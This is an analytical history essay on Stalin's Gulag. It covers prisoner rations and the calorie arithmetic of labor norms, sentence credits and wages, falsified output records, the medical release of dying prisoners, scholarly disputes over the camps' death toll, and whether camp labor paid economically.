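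The Gulag also issued several versions of the secret list of illnesses that defined an invalid. The definition mattered because invalids could qualify for early release. Golfo Alexopoulos examines these lists in *Illness and Inhumanity in Stalin's Gulag* (2017). According to Nakonechnyi (2020), in a Russian review of the book titled *Golfo Alexopoulos. Illness and Inhumanity in Stalin’s Gulag*, she found that only the last stages of a disease, such as third-degree starvation or tuberculosis with disintegrating lungs, justified release.

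After the inspection, the prisoner joined a brigade led by another prisoner and received an output norm. Norilsk used the same norms as civilian enterprises farther south, although some orders lowered them for the physically weak. The camp often rewarded or punished the brigade as a whole, so a weak worker could reduce the others' rations, which gave them a reason to want him gone. Some brigades still helped such men.

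From 1935 the camps also sorted prisoners by activity. Group A worked in production or construction, and Group B did administrative and support jobs. Groups C and D did not work, because they were ill, in transit or in isolation, or because they refused. Camp managers tried to keep Group A large. In the 1940s it made up 70 to 75 percent of all Gulag prisoners, and more than 80 percent at Norilsk.

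In August 1939 the NKVD issued detailed ration scales, with rules for raising and lowering them. A 1957 CIA report on Soviet camps lists the guaranteed ration that prisoners received until 1952. The camps gave extra food to prisoners who exceeded the norm. The listed ration is presumably from the postwar years, since wartime rations were lower. The table's calorie values per gram are assumptions based on ordinary foods.

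| Food | Grams a day | Calories per gram | Calories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 650 | 2.0 | 1,300 |
| Grain | 122 | 3.4 | 415 |
| Flour | 10 | 3.4 | 34 |
| Potatoes and vegetables | 500 | 0.6 | 300 |
| Fat | 15 | 9.0 | 135 |
| Sugar | 20 | 4.0 | 80 |
| Fish | 75 | 1.0 | 75 |
| Meat | 45 | 1.5 | 68 |
| Total | | | about 2,400 |

The total is close to the standard 1974 camp ration of 2,450 calories, listed in A Chronicle of Current Events' *Food Norms for Prisoners, 1974* (2016). A Red Army soldier in September 1941 was supposed to get 150 grams of meat and 50 grams of fat, according to The Moscow Times (2017), more than three times as much of each. Prisoners often got less than the official amounts because cooks, guards and other prisoners stole food.

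### The arithmetic of a missed norm

Many prisoners felled trees with handsaws and axes, and some worked up to 14 hours a day, according to Gulag History's *Work in the Gulag*. A rough calculation shows what this did to a man on the ration above. It rests on these assumptions:

- He works ten hours, sleeps eight and spends the other six walking, queuing and standing for roll calls.
- He uses 65 calories an hour at rest and 120 while walking and standing.
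- Felling at the full norm takes 300 calories an hour, including pauses, which is low for this kind of work. The part above resting level rises and falls with his output.
- If he misses the norm, he gets a penalty ration of 400 grams of bread and half of everything else, about 1,350 calories. Memoirs often mention 300 to 400 grams of bread.
- If he exceeds the norm by a quarter, he gets 200 grams of extra bread, or 400 calories.

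The example does not account for theft, parcels from home, the extra energy the body needs in the cold, or how a thinner body needs less food.

| Share of the norm met | Calories used | Calories eaten | Daily shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125% | 4,830 | 2,800 | 2,030 |
| 100% | 4,240 | 2,400 | 1,840 |
| 70% | 3,540 | 1,350 | 2,190 |
| 40% | 2,830 | 1,350 | 1,480 |
| 0% | 1,890 | 1,350 | 540 |

A man who fells trees and meets the norm is already starving on the full ration. A kilogram of body tissue holds roughly 7,000 calories, so at his calorie deficit he loses a kilogram about every four days and cannot keep this up for long. The exact energy needed for felling hardly affects this conclusion, because the full ration would cover his day only if felling trees took no more energy than standing in line.

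If a prisoner weakens and his output drops to 70 percent of the norm, he burns about 700 fewer calories but receives 1,050 fewer in food. His calorie shortfall grows, so he weakens faster and misses the norm by more the next day. His shortfall would be smaller than that of a man who met the norm only if his output fell below about 55 percent of it.

Judged by calories alone, a prisoner did best by not working. This helps explain why the NKVD did not rely on hunger to make prisoners work. Its instructions of August 1939 allowed camps to punish a prisoner who broke work discipline by isolating him for twenty days, stopping his letters for six months or moving him to worse quarters. Prisoners who kept refusing to work faced new criminal charges.

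Exceeding the norm did not solve the problem either. In the example, the extra work burns almost 590 calories, but the extra bread supplies only 400. In 1937 Norilsk introduced 400 grams of "bonus bread", about 800 calories, which would have replaced the extra energy used in working a third above the norm. But the managers introduced it to save on cash bonuses and took the bread out of the basic allotment. Alexopoulos finds that hard workers on the highest rations still often died of malnutrition. Varlam Shalamov, who survived the Kolyma camps, recorded a prisoners' saying that the big ration killed, not the small one.

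Camp officials knew some of this. Borodkin and Ertz note that they had to cut rations cautiously, because a weakened prisoner could not meet his norm and, at Norilsk, often developed dysentery or tuberculosis. A cut immediately reduced the cost of upkeep, *C*, but the cost of replacing the prisoner, *R*, came later and might fall on a different manager.

### Days off the sentence

Gulag officials considered workday credits one of their best incentives. A prisoner who met or exceeded his norm had days taken off his sentence. The political police adopted the credits in the early 1930s and used them widely on the White Sea canal, and almost all camps soon followed. Ertz (2003), in *Trading Effort for Freedom*, describes early corruption in which local staff gave credits to shirkers from criminal gangs, while some hard workers got none.

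In 1939 Lavrenty Beria, the new head of the NKVD, had the credits that shortened sentences abolished and canceled those that prisoners had already earned. He complained that the best prisoners were leaving after serving a half or a third of their sentences. He replaced the credits with better food, cash bonuses and family visits. According to Khlevnyuk, in *The Economy of the OGPU, NKVD and MVD of the USSR, 1930-1953*, abolishing the credits stabilized the workforce but removed the camps' most effective incentive.

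After the war Gulag officials asked for credits to be restored and got them at a few construction sites. At some of these sites, the number of prisoners exceeding the norm by more than a quarter reportedly doubled, to over half the workers. The government suspended credits in March 1948, restored them in May for the Kolyma camps, then extended them to other high-priority projects. Khlevnyuk reports that by September 1950 the camps using credits held more than 27 percent of all prisoners. Ertz gives the same share for the beginning of that year, so one of the dates is probably wrong. Both figures include prisoners in the eligible camps who earned no credits. The share reached 40 percent at the start of 1953, and credits were in use at practically all camps by the autumn of 1954.

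The table below shows how generous the credits were under the standard scale of 1948. A norm-year is a year of work at exactly the norm. The figures assume a prisoner with a ten-year sentence who earns credits every day from the start and whose output is at the bottom of each range.

| Share of the norm met | Days credited per day worked | Years served | Norm-years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, no credits | 0 | 10 | 10 |
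| 100–110% | 0.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 121–135% | 1 | 5 | 6.1 |
| 151% or more | 2 | 3.3 | 5.0 |

Credits shortened the sentences of prisoners who worked harder, so the camp gained output immediately but got less work from each of them in total. In a hypothetical camp of 1,000 prisoners with ten-year sentences, 100 arrive and 100 leave each year. If credits raise everyone's output by a fifth and halve the time they have left, production immediately rises by a fifth, but 200 prisoners now leave each year while only 100 arrive. After about twenty months production is back to its original level, and after five years the camp has 500 prisoners and 60 percent of its original output.

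Ertz calculates that officials trying to maximize total output would have accepted this trade-off only if they discounted future production by more than 50 percent a year. He thinks the Gulag's leaders looked further ahead than that. Since each prisoner cost about the same to keep, he concludes that they cared more about output per prisoner than about total output.

His model assumes that the state lost a worker when it released a prisoner, which was often untrue. Norilsk had 25,000 "free" workers in 1950, of whom 15,000 were former convicts, and many released prisoners were not allowed to leave the city. The courts also kept sending new prisoners, regardless of what happened to the old ones. V. S. Zverev, the director of Norilsk, had little reason to worry about losing workers. Within weeks of receiving the credit scale in 1950, he asked for easier terms, arguing that prisoners could exceed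 the norms in the Arctic only through superhuman effort. He also applied his own scale before it had legal force.

Skilled prisoners were harder to replace. By 1953 officials were complaining in a report on Norilsk that the best-qualified prisoners had left during the previous two years and that 80 percent of the new arrivals had no qualifications. Credits freed the people with the highest *R* first, as Beria had complained in 1939.

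### Cash wages

The camps paid small bonuses from the early 1930s. Borodkin and Ertz's *Compensation Versus Coercion in the Soviet GULAG* puts them at 1.5 to 2 rubles a day for prisoners who met their norms. In 1950 the government introduced regular wages, based on civilian rates but lower. The camp deducted food, clothing and taxes, and had to leave the prisoner at least a tenth of what he earned.

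At Norilsk the average worker received about 225 rubles a month in cash between 1951 and 1953, roughly 15 percent of the pay for comparable civilian jobs. More than 8,000 prisoners received less than 75 rubles, while almost 5,000 received over 500.

The police minister, Sergei Kruglov, had argued that prisoners would use their wages to buy food and become fit for more work. At Vorkuta, an Arctic coal-mining camp, food sales in the camp shops rose from 2.2 million rubles in the first half of 1950 to 11.5 million in the second, according to the camp's director. The share of prisoners working in production also rose, from 58 to 65 percent.

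The ministry provided no extra money for wages in 1950. Camps such as Norilsk covered part of the wages by spending less than budgeted on food and clothing. Prisoners who earned good wages could make up the difference in the shop, but those too weak to earn much may have eaten worse than before.

### Padded figures and sick workers

Because food depended on recorded output, prisoners falsified the records, a practice they called *tufta*. Evgenia Ginzburg, who felled trees on the Kolyma, describes in her memoirs how she and her partner found logs that others had stacked, sawed a thin slice off the ends to make them look freshly cut, and turned them in as their own. In the energy example, a trick like this could gain a prisoner 1,050 calories a day with hardly any effort.

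Welsh (2023) interprets padding as a strategy of labor resistance to the way the Gulag audited work. That interpretation fits the prisoners better than their bosses, who also padded figures because they had plans to fulfill. Khlevnyuk notes that the ministry financed many projects according to actual spending, without designs or estimates, which made false reports easier. Padding one brigade's figures could deprive another of food or pay. According to a 1951 ministry report, record keepers, many of them prisoners, credited one brigade's work to another, sometimes because violent gangs threatened them.

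Managers also bent the rules. Norilsk was supposed to stop outdoor work in extreme cold and wind. Weather records show at least 33 days between October and May that met the standard, but in 1947 the camp recorded an average of only two idle days per worker. That average includes people who worked indoors, but they can hardly account for the whole gap.

Camp doctors faced the same pressure to keep prisoners at work, and many could excuse only a fixed number. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, a former prisoner, shows this in his novel *One Day in the Life of Ivan Denisovich* (1962), where a medical orderly may exempt two men each morning and has already done so when the hero arrives with a fever. Such quotas kept sick people at work, as Pohl's limit on sick prisoners did in the German camps.

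Doctors also declared very weak prisoners fit for work. In an article for the Hoover Institution, Alexopoulos describes how Antoni Ekart, a former prisoner, went to the infirmary when he was close to collapse. The doctor pinched his flesh and told him it was "too early", since the camp would have no workers left if the infirmary admitted people in his condition. Even officially disabled prisoners often had to work. They made toys and sandals, picked berries or cleaned barracks, and those who missed their targets got less food.

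Nakonechnyi describes the doctors as facing two conflicting demands. Moscow threatened to punish them if too many prisoners died or became invalids, but it also insisted on sending as many people as possible to work, and it did not supply enough food or medicine to meet both demands. He argues that nobody could meet them without falsifying the statistics. Reclassifying a starving man as fit reduced the recorded number of invalids and increased the number of workers.

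### Exhaustion by policy or by shortage

Alexopoulos argues that the Gulag's leaders deliberately designed these practices to get as much work as possible from prisoners at each stage of their decline and then discharge them when they were near death. Her evidence includes prisoner transfers between camps. High-priority camps such as Norilsk and Vorkuta took the healthiest people, and exhausted prisoners went to lower-priority colonies.

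These transfers make Norilsk's low death rate less impressive. In 1942 and 1943, about 25 percent of all Soviet camp prisoners died each year, but only 5.5 percent of those at Norilsk did. Borodkin and Ertz attribute the difference to medical selection before prisoners left for Norilsk and to somewhat better living conditions there. Both must have helped, and replacing a worker was expensive because the camp had to ship a new one to the Arctic. But if Norilsk also sent away people it had worn out, some of its deaths were recorded elsewhere, as happened with the Neuengamme subcamps.

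Other historians stress shortage and disorder more than design. Borodkin and Ertz read thousands of pages of inspection reports and found that the central administration wanted prisoners fit enough to meet its plans. It issued orders on food, clothing and housing, while many camp managers were cruel or indifferent. This account may be too favorable to the central administration, which also set the production plans and ration scales, but it does show that the Gulag's leaders saw the prisoners' exhaustion as a loss.

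Nakonechnyi (2020) found in his Oxford thesis on medical release, *'Factory of invalids'*, that releases of invalids rose during war and famine and fell when supplies improved. The numbers should not have followed the food supply so closely if the main cause had been a steady policy of working prisoners to exhaustion. Alexopoulos believes that this form of exploitation peaked after the war, but Nakonechnyi points out in his review that she counted transfers within the camp system as releases.

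The timing favors shortage as an explanation for the prisoners' poor condition. In 1942, when the whole country was hungry, a third of Gulag prisoners could do only light work or none. But shortage does not explain why the camps gave the least food to prisoners who were already failing. Officials kept output-linked rations in better years too, even though they knew that cutting a weak prisoner's food made him weaker.

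Many camps also had recovery sections, where exhausted prisoners rested for a few weeks on better food. Historians who stress shortage can cite these as evidence that the authorities wanted to keep their workers alive. The sections are also consistent with Alexopoulos's reading, because a prisoner who regained some strength usually went back to the same kind of work and again had to meet a norm to earn his full ration.

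## The release of dying Soviet prisoners and the death statistics

From 1923, Soviet law allowed courts to free convicts who were gravely and incurably ill. In the camps this was known as *aktirovka*, from the word for certifying that worn-out clothes or broken machines were beyond repair. Nakonechnyi, who wrote the first detailed history of medical release, estimates that about a million prisoners left the Gulag this way between 1930 and 1955. Many of them died within days or weeks, and the Gulag's official death figures do not include these deaths.

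### Who qualified

A commission of camp doctors first certified the prisoner as an invalid. A camp procurator, one of the state prosecutors who supervised places of detention, then reviewed the case. A court under the Ministry of Justice usually made the final decision.

In her article for the Hoover Institution, Alexopoulos lists some of the conditions that qualified prisoners for release, including failing kidneys, inoperable tumors, frequent epileptic seizures, marked senility, and malnutrition so severe that it was incurable or would take months to treat.

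A sick prisoner could die before the camp answered a request for release. In November 1952 a man named Smirnov asked the Volzhlag camp to release his sick wife. She died on 24 January, and in February the camp's deputy medical chief wrote back that there were no legal grounds to free her.

Many prisoners could not apply for release, however ill they were. The rules changed with each release campaign, as this table based on Nakonechnyi's figures shows.

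| Campaign | Released | Political prisoners | Excluded nationalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1941 to mid-1942 | 99,004 | Excluded | Germans, Finns, Romanians, Hungarians, Italians, Lithuanians, Latvians, Estonians |
| Autumn 1942 to May 1944 | 341,361 | Some eligible | Germans, Finns, Romanians, Hungarians, Italians |
| May 1944 to summer 1945 | 51,297 | Excluded | Germans, Finns, Romanians, Hungarians, Italians |
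| September 1946 to May 1954 | 155,942 | Excluded | None |
| May 1954 to 1955 | 44,136 | Eligible | None |

Including the invalids freed in the 1953 amnesty and some smaller groups, the documented total for 1941 to 1955 is 758,443. The rules on political prisoners were loosest during the war, when the camps held the most dying people. Shmul Ashkinazi, whose case file appears in J-Doc's *I Consider My Arrest Unjust*, was serving ten years for espionage and anti-Soviet agitation when the authorities released him as incurably ill in 1943. A year later, they would probably have kept him in the camp because of his conviction.

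### What a camp chief gained

An invalid used up rations while producing little or nothing, and he was likely to die, which would count against the camp. Releasing him improved all the figures Moscow used to judge the camp chief.

A hypothetical camp holds 100,000 prisoners, of whom 70,000 work, and records 5,000 deaths in a year, a death rate of 5 percent. It also releases 3,000 prisoners who are too ill to work, and half of them die soon afterward. Including those 1,500 deaths would raise the toll to 6,500 and the death rate to 6.5 percent, but the camp still reports 5 percent. The releases also raise the share of prisoners who work from 70 percent to just over 72 percent, without any increase in the number working.

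Officials openly discussed among themselves how releasing dying prisoners kept recorded deaths down. In 1935 the procurator of the Dmitlag camp asked Moscow to speed up these releases because prisoners were dying before the paperwork was finished, which raised the camp's death rate. In 1945 the head of the camp health service in the Molotov region told her superior that deaths there were high because the camps had almost stopped releasing incurable prisoners. In December 1942 Beria approved the release of sick Volga Germans from forced labor, in part to avoid a rise in recorded deaths. At some camps, officials listed prisoners who had already died as discharged.

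In the terms used earlier, *G* was negative for an invalid because his death in custody embarrassed the camp chief. This applied only while the man was registered at the camp, so the chief had no reason to care whether he got home alive after his release.

Other officials objected to how freely the camps used medical release. During the famine of 1946 and 1947, the courts sent hundreds of thousands of people to the Gulag for theft. Many were already starving, and some camps released the sickest almost on arrival. In 1948 the justice minister complained that the police ministry was discarding useless prisoners for purely economic reasons. Camps submitted 22,082 cases for medical release in the first quarter of that year and 4,500 in the third.

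### What happened to the released

The rules required camps to send released invalids to relatives, civilian hospitals or exile. These arrangements broke down in 1942 and 1943. Hospitals and homes for invalids accepted at most 3.5 percent of those released, and many invalids had no relatives who could fetch them. Moscow still told the camps to move them out quickly. Any food the camps provided for the journey was rye bread and salt fish, at most 1,400 calories a day, and this diet could cause fatal diarrhea in a starving person.

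Nakonechnyi follows the released prisoners through three stages. Some never left the camp and died in its barracks or hospital as legally free citizens. Others died on trains and in railway stations. A medical isolation ward at Tashkent's passenger station recorded deaths among them throughout 1943. The rest reached their destinations, where some soon died and others recovered and lived into old age. The Hoover Institution article retells the story of Ivan Bragin, a peasant released from a camp in February 1944, who slipped on an icy road a few hundred meters from the hospital and froze to death.

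Deaths in the first group left the clearest records. In the spring of 1943 V. G. Nasedkin, the head of the Gulag, ordered 112 camps and regional administrations to count deaths among released people still on their premises, but separately from prisoners' deaths. Nakonechnyi found some of these counts and added them to the official figures for three camps and two colonies. The official figures had understated deaths by 20 to 50 percent over periods of four to eleven months. The understatement in the invented example is near the bottom of that range.

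These five places were very different, so the undercount is unlikely to have been a local peculiarity. But he could only use places whose records he had found, and all five counts come from 1943 to 1945, so they are strong evidence only for the war years.

### The official series

The Gulag's own reports show about 1.7 million deaths among its roughly 18 million prisoners between 1930 and 1955. The death rate reached 15 percent in the famine year of 1933, then fell to between 2 and 5 percent for most of the decade. It rose above 5 percent in 1938, when the Great Terror overfilled the camps. In 1942 and 1943, the death rate was between 20 and 25 percent. Khlevnyuk gives 1,005,000 deaths for 1941 to 1945, nearly three-fifths of the 1930 to 1955 total.

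Many historians took these numbers to be nearly complete because they were secret. Stephen Wheatcroft compared them to the private accounts of a mafia boss, who might cheat on his taxes but needs to know his real income. But the officials who compiled the figures could be punished for high death rates, and secrecy did not stop camp officials from deceiving Moscow, or Moscow from helping them do it.

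The death statistics omit other deaths besides those after release. The figure for 1933 does not include the Kolyma camps. The statistics also exclude a separate prison system that the justice ministries of the Soviet republics ran until late 1934. It held almost 800,000 people in May 1933 and seems to have had even higher death rates than the police camps, but nobody knows how many people died in it. Special settlers and the nearly 700,000 people whom the police shot in 1937 and 1938 are also missing from the statistics.

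### Six million deaths

In *Illness and Inhumanity in Stalin's Gulag*, Alexopoulos argued that at least six million people died because of the camps, about a third of everyone who passed through them. She added more than four million deaths after release to the 1.7 million on record. She thought releases of dying prisoners peaked between 1945 and 1953.

Much of this depends on how she read one heading in the Gulag's reports, "directed to other places of detention". She took it to mean dying invalids whom the camps were moving to special settlements. She counted 484,693 people leaving the colonies in three months of 1948 and concluded that the Gulag had discharged nearly a quarter of its prisoners in that time.

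Nakonechnyi criticizes her for treating these transfers within the camp system as releases. He notes that officials used the term "places of detention" for prisons and colonies, never for special settlements. A prisoner whom the Gulag moved three times would appear under the heading three times without ever being freed. Court records show 38,100 medical releases in all of 1948.

He also objects that she presumed released invalids were dying, though she had no large-scale data on what became of them, and that she never established how many the camps released. In his thesis he adds that she extrapolated from data on prisoners' capacity for work. Many people with poor medical grades stayed alive for years, although such grades are a sign of bad health.

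The official figures for the postwar years are also hard to reconcile with her account.

| Year | Recorded deaths | Death rate | Medical releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 31,038 | 2.2% | 15,175 |
| 1947 | 70,680 | 3.6% | 58,326 |
| 1948 | 51,561 | 2.3% | 38,100 |
| 1949 | 29,692 | 1.2% | 6,698 |
| 1950 | 24,674 | 1.0% | 12,129 |
| 1951 | 23,548 | 0.9% | 14,726 |
| 1952 | 19,786 | 0.8% | 9,335 |

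When the government restricted releases in 1948, both releases and recorded deaths fell. If the camps had kept recorded deaths down mainly by releasing dying prisoners, recorded deaths should have risen. Better food and living conditions most likely explain the drop in deaths, and former prisoners also remembered life in the camps improving after 1947.

A death toll of six million looks far too high. Even if all of the roughly one million medically released prisoners had died immediately, the total would be about 2.7 million. To reach six million, roughly a quarter of the people who left the Gulag alive would have had to die soon afterward. Some prisoners released for other reasons, including those who had served their full sentences, were certainly very ill too, but nobody has shown that they died in anything like these numbers.

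For decades, most historians counted released invalids as survivors and cited a survival rate of 90 percent. Alexopoulos was right to challenge this count. Nakonechnyi credits her with reopening the question and calls the chapter on medical release the most important achievement of her book.

### Between two and three million

Nakonechnyi estimates 2.5 million deaths. He starts from about a million medical releases and assumes that 85 percent of the people released in years of war or famine died as a result of their imprisonment. This adds 800,000 to 850,000 deaths to the official 1.7 million. His low estimate of about 2 million assumes that 30 percent of all those released died, and his high estimate of about 2.7 million assumes that they all did.

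There are good reasons to assume a high death rate among prisoners released during the war years. Their most common diagnosis was advanced starvation, often with tuberculosis, and the journey home could kill even people in better condition. Certified invalids accounted for 67 percent of all deaths that the Gulag recorded in 1945, and those whom doctors had judged too ill to keep were likely to continue dying after release. However, some prisoners bribed their way onto the release lists.

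But he acknowledges that the 85 percent is an educated guess, and it is unclear whom it covers. He describes the other 15 percent as people who lived to old age. Elsewhere he identifies a group of chronically ill people who survived the journey but died several years later, and he does not explain whether the 85 percent includes them. Wheatcroft has pointed out that prisons everywhere damage the health of people who die long after leaving them. An estimate that counted only deaths within six months of release might be much lower.

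The central estimate also relies heavily on poorly documented years. The records show about 611,000 medical releases in 1941 to 1945, 1947 and 1948. Applying the 85 percent to these gives 520,000 deaths. More than a third of his additional deaths must therefore come from the 1930s, from calmer postwar years or from an allowance for missing records. For the 1930s he had only fragmentary evidence. One camp near Tashkent, with an average population of about 18,000, released almost 2,700 sick prisoners in two months of 1933. That summer Gulag officials planned to release 64,000 invalids in ten weeks, nearly as many people as the camps recorded as dead all year.

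The total number of deaths was probably more than two million, but the evidence gives little reason to prefer 2.5 million to 2.2 million. Nakonechnyi published his research on these deaths as *The Gulag's "Dead Souls"* in a forum in the journal *Kritika* (Fall 2022). Wheatcroft responded there with an article on 1939 to 1945, and Nakonechnyi replied in *Gulag Medical Releases*, which he posted online in 2024.

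### Records that would narrow the range

The most useful documents would be the camps' replies to Nasedkin's 1943 order. A full set would show how many released prisoners died on the premises of each camp from that spring onward. Reports from railway hospitals and railway prosecutors could show how many died on the journey.

Deaths at home are the hardest to count. If historians could match the names of released prisoners with civilian death registers, even for a few districts, they could replace the assumed 85 percent with a measured share. They could also see how many had died within a month, six months or five years of release, so readers could choose their own cutoff.

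The 1930s may never become as clear, because most of the Gulag's central medical and prisoner records from that decade no longer exist. Historians would have to fill the gap with local files, but Russia's security agencies still hold most camp archives and rarely grant access. Even complete local files would need checking against other sources. In a blog post on the special settlements, Nakonechnyi questions whether officials there reliably separated deaths from escapes. By early 1932, half a million of the peasants deported as kulaks were missing from the settlements, and the surviving documents do not show how many had escaped and how many had died.

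## Whether Soviet camp labor paid

The Soviet camps probably cost more than two million people their lives, and historians disagree about what the state got in return. They disagree partly because they are answering different questions:

- Did a prisoner produce as much as a free worker?
- Did the camps cover their own costs?
- Were prisoners cheaper than free workers in the far north, where few people wanted to live?
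- Did the Soviet state as a whole gain from their labor?

Camp labor could pay by one measure and not by another. A prisoner who worked badly could still be cheaper than a free worker whom the state had to pay extra to live in the Arctic. And a camp could make a profit even if its prisoners would have produced more at home.

### Output per prisoner

Ryabova (2025), in *The Economics of Forced Labor in the Soviet Union*, surveyed Russian research on the camps and found that historians lack the material for a thorough comparison of camp and civilian production. Indirect evidence suggests that prisoners usually produced less in a day than free workers. According to Khlevnyuk, 26 to 28 percent of prisoners on piecework missed their norms in 1951 and 1952. This proves little without a comparable figure for free workers, but the police ministry evidently thought free workers did better. In January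 1951 its minister, Kruglov, asked to release 6,000 prisoners early and employ them as free workers on two hydroelectric stations, because the sites did not have enough skilled people to operate the machinery.

Prisoners also had less help from machines. In early 1940 inspectors found that excavators on the NKVD's building sites were working at 40 percent of capacity and tractors at 11 percent. One powerful imported excavator had stood idle for three years. Khlevnyuk, in *The Economy of the Gulag*, writes that the camps often had better equipment than civilian enterprises but lacked mechanics, so managers worked the prisoners harder. Civilian loggers hauled more than 90 percent of their timber by machine in 1939. Khlevnyuk puts the camps' share at 67 percent in one essay and 24 percent in another. Some of the gap in output was therefore due to management rather than to how hard the prisoners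 tried.

At Norilsk, free workers and prisoners mostly did different jobs, so comparing their output directly would be misleading. Borodkin and Ertz found that 30 percent of the free workers in construction had engineering or technical posts, compared with 3 to 5 percent of the prisoners, and that prisoners got the heaviest work. The camp could also make prisoners work more days. Its production workers averaged 349 days in 1942 and 308 in 1949. A prisoner who worked 349 days could produce nearly 12 percent less per day than one who worked 308 and still match that prisoner's output for the year. Norilsk could sustain such a schedule better than most camps because it received healthier prisoners.

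### Costs, subsidies and unpaid bills

The Kolyma gold mines, run by the police trust Dalstroi, are the best case for the view that some camps made money. The region produced less than two tons of gold in the six years to 1933 and 80 tons in 1940, the record year according to Grebenyuk and Zelyak in *Gold Mining Cost in Dalstroy*. In 1939 the government set an accounting price of 6.9 rubles a gram for Dalstroi's gold, while gold from civilian enterprises cost 15.3 to 16.7 rubles.

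Khlevnyuk attributes this advantage to rich deposits, which Dalstroi mined first. Between 1935 and 1938 a cubic meter of washed sand contained 19 to 27 grams of gold, but by 1946 and 1947 it contained only about 7, so prisoners had to wash roughly three to four times as much sand for each kilogram. Robert Conquest, in his *Foreword* to a volume on the Gulag economy, similarly considers the Kolyma mines profitable while the ore lay near the surface. Free miners would also have produced cheap gold from sand this rich, so the price is weak evidence of the value of using prisoners.

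Dalstroi's gold output grew mostly because the state sent more prisoners. In 1933 a Dalstroi official told the government that one man in the gold fields needed about a ton of goods a year and produced a kilogram of gold. Dalstroi had 36,000 prisoners at the start of 1935 and mined roughly 18 tons a year between 1934 and 1936, or half a kilogram per prisoner. In 1940 it mined 80 tons with about 180,000 prisoners, slightly less than half a kilogram each. Many of these prisoners built roads or did other work instead of mining, but the state had to feed them too.

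The government might have accepted a loss on the gold anyway. Grebenyuk, in *The gold factor and Soviet gold industry during the Stalin Epoch*, argues that estimates of loss and revenue did not determine how the industry developed. Soviet leaders wanted gold because they believed it was essential to Western economies.

Norilsk also produced the nickel the state wanted, but late and over budget. In 1935 the government expected the complex to produce 10,000 tons a year from 1938. Ertz finds in *Building Norilsk* that it first came close to this in 1945. The estimated construction cost rose from 515 million rubles in 1938 to 1.3 billion, partly because geologists found richer ore and the planners decided to finish processing the metal on site. In 1936 the builders completed only 51 percent of the planned physical work but spent 21 percent more than planned on materials. By 1954, when the police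 ministry handed Norilsk to civilian industry, it was producing a quarter of Soviet nickel.

The camps also had to pay for guards, whose numbers grew faster than the number of prisoners. The figures below come from Gregory's *An Introduction to the Economics of the Gulag*.

| Start of year | Prisoners | Guards | Guards per 100 prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 1.9 million | 107,000 | 5.6 |
| 1947 | 1.7 million | 91,000 | 5.3 |
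| 1951 | 2.5 million | 223,000 | 8.9 |
| 1953 | 2.5 million | 257,000 | 10.2 |

If 70 of every 100 prisoners worked in production or construction, as in many camps in the 1940s, the state in 1953 was using about 110 adults, prisoners and guards together, to get 70 such workers. The true total is somewhat lower than 110 because many guards were themselves prisoners and are counted twice.

The state budget paid for some of the prisoners who did not work. In one report, Gulag officials complained that this subsidy covered only the disabled and those waiting in transit camps, and was smaller than the cost of keeping nonworking prisoners. Working prisoners' earnings had to cover the rest. From 1948 the ministry repeatedly tried to get the state budget to fund the Gulag directly. Officials asking for money have reason to exaggerate their costs, but they would hardly have wanted an automatic subsidy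 if the camps had been making reliable profits.

Hiring out prisoners brought in money, at least on paper. The number working for other ministries rose from 255,000 in 1941 to 636,000 in 1950. The ministries wanted strong, skilled men, but the Gulag preferred to send them women, older people and the unskilled. In 1950 the ministries claimed the Gulag owed them 125,000 prisoners, and the Gulag accused them of holding on to 33,000 of its own. Many enterprises did not pay for the prisoners they hired. In April 1947 the government ordered them to settle their debts from the money set aside for wages. If a bill was more than a month overdue, the police could take the prisoners back and charge the enterprise for the transport.

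The ministries' eagerness for prisoners is weak evidence that prisoners were valuable workers, because an enterprise that can avoid paying will ask for anyone of even slight use to it. In July 1940 Stalin told the Central Committee that the constant requests for prisoners were "a disgrace", but the requests continued.

### The price of free labor in the Arctic

In the same speech, Stalin accepted using prisoners "in the remote corners" but called it very impractical in city factories. The wages at Norilsk suggest that he was at least partly right.

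In the late 1940s, a free worker who signed a three-year contract at Norilsk received a supplement that started at 100 percent of his basic wage and rose over time. After two and a half years he got a six-month paid vacation and free transport home. If his vacation pay included the supplement, he earned 36 months of double wages for 30 months of work, or at least 2.4 times the basic wage for each month worked.

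Suppose a free worker costs 100 in central Russia and 240 at Norilsk, and a prisoner produces 60 percent as much. For the same output, the prisoner is cheaper only if his food, housing and guarding cost less than 60 in central Russia or less than 144 at Norilsk. Supplies cost more in the Arctic, but free workers also needed food, fuel and housing, so the comparison still favors using prisoners there.

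Civilian officials did not want the job of developing the Norilsk deposits. By 1933 only about 500 people were exploring and developing them, too few to make much progress. Sergo Ordzhonikidze, the minister of heavy industry, then asked Stalin to give the project to the police because of their "enormous experience" of building in extremely difficult conditions. His ministry could presumably have found more workers if the government had been willing to pay them enough.

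Norilsk's managers found it cheaper to employ former prisoners than to guard prisoners or pay newcomers the full Arctic rate. In 1941 the plant had more than four prisoners for every free worker, but by 1949 it had only about two. Most of the additional free workers were former prisoners, many of them still tied to the city, who received ordinary wages without the northern supplements. The state did not have to guard them or persuade them to stay. The saving came from preventing them from leaving, so the state could have had much of it without keeping people in a camp.

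### Canals and railways of little use

Even if prisoners built something cheaply, the state gained only if the thing was worth building. The White Sea Canal was the first great construction project of the camps. Stalin wanted it so that submarines and warships could move from the Baltic to the White Sea, and he expected it to carry freight and open up the north. Aleksei Rykov, the head of the government, and Vyacheslav Molotov, one of Stalin's most loyal associates, both objected. But the OGPU held many newly arrested peasants, and the canal would employ 140,000 of them. Khlevnyuk thinks the government would probably not have attempted it without them.

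The prisoners finished the canal in about two years. It was so shallow that only small ships could pass, and warships had enormous trouble getting through. Officials soon discussed deepening it and adding a second line of locks, but did neither. Ships used 44 percent of its capacity in 1940, mostly to carry freight for nearby enterprises, and only 20 percent in 1950.

The railway from Salekhard to Igarka, near the Arctic Circle, was worse. The government spent 3.3 billion rubles on it, about a quarter of the police ministry's original construction plan for 1953, and never finished it. After Stalin died, the builders left camps and locomotives behind on the tundra.

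Stalin's government had wasted railway labor in this way before the war. By 1938 it had started and then suspended nearly 5,000 kilometers of line, while the whole Soviet network grew by only 4,500 kilometers between 1933 and 1939. Prisoners had built much of the abandoned track. In September 1940 the government also stopped work on a power station at Kuibyshev, on the Volga, after spending 126.7 million rubles. Officials said they needed the workers for a new system of canals.

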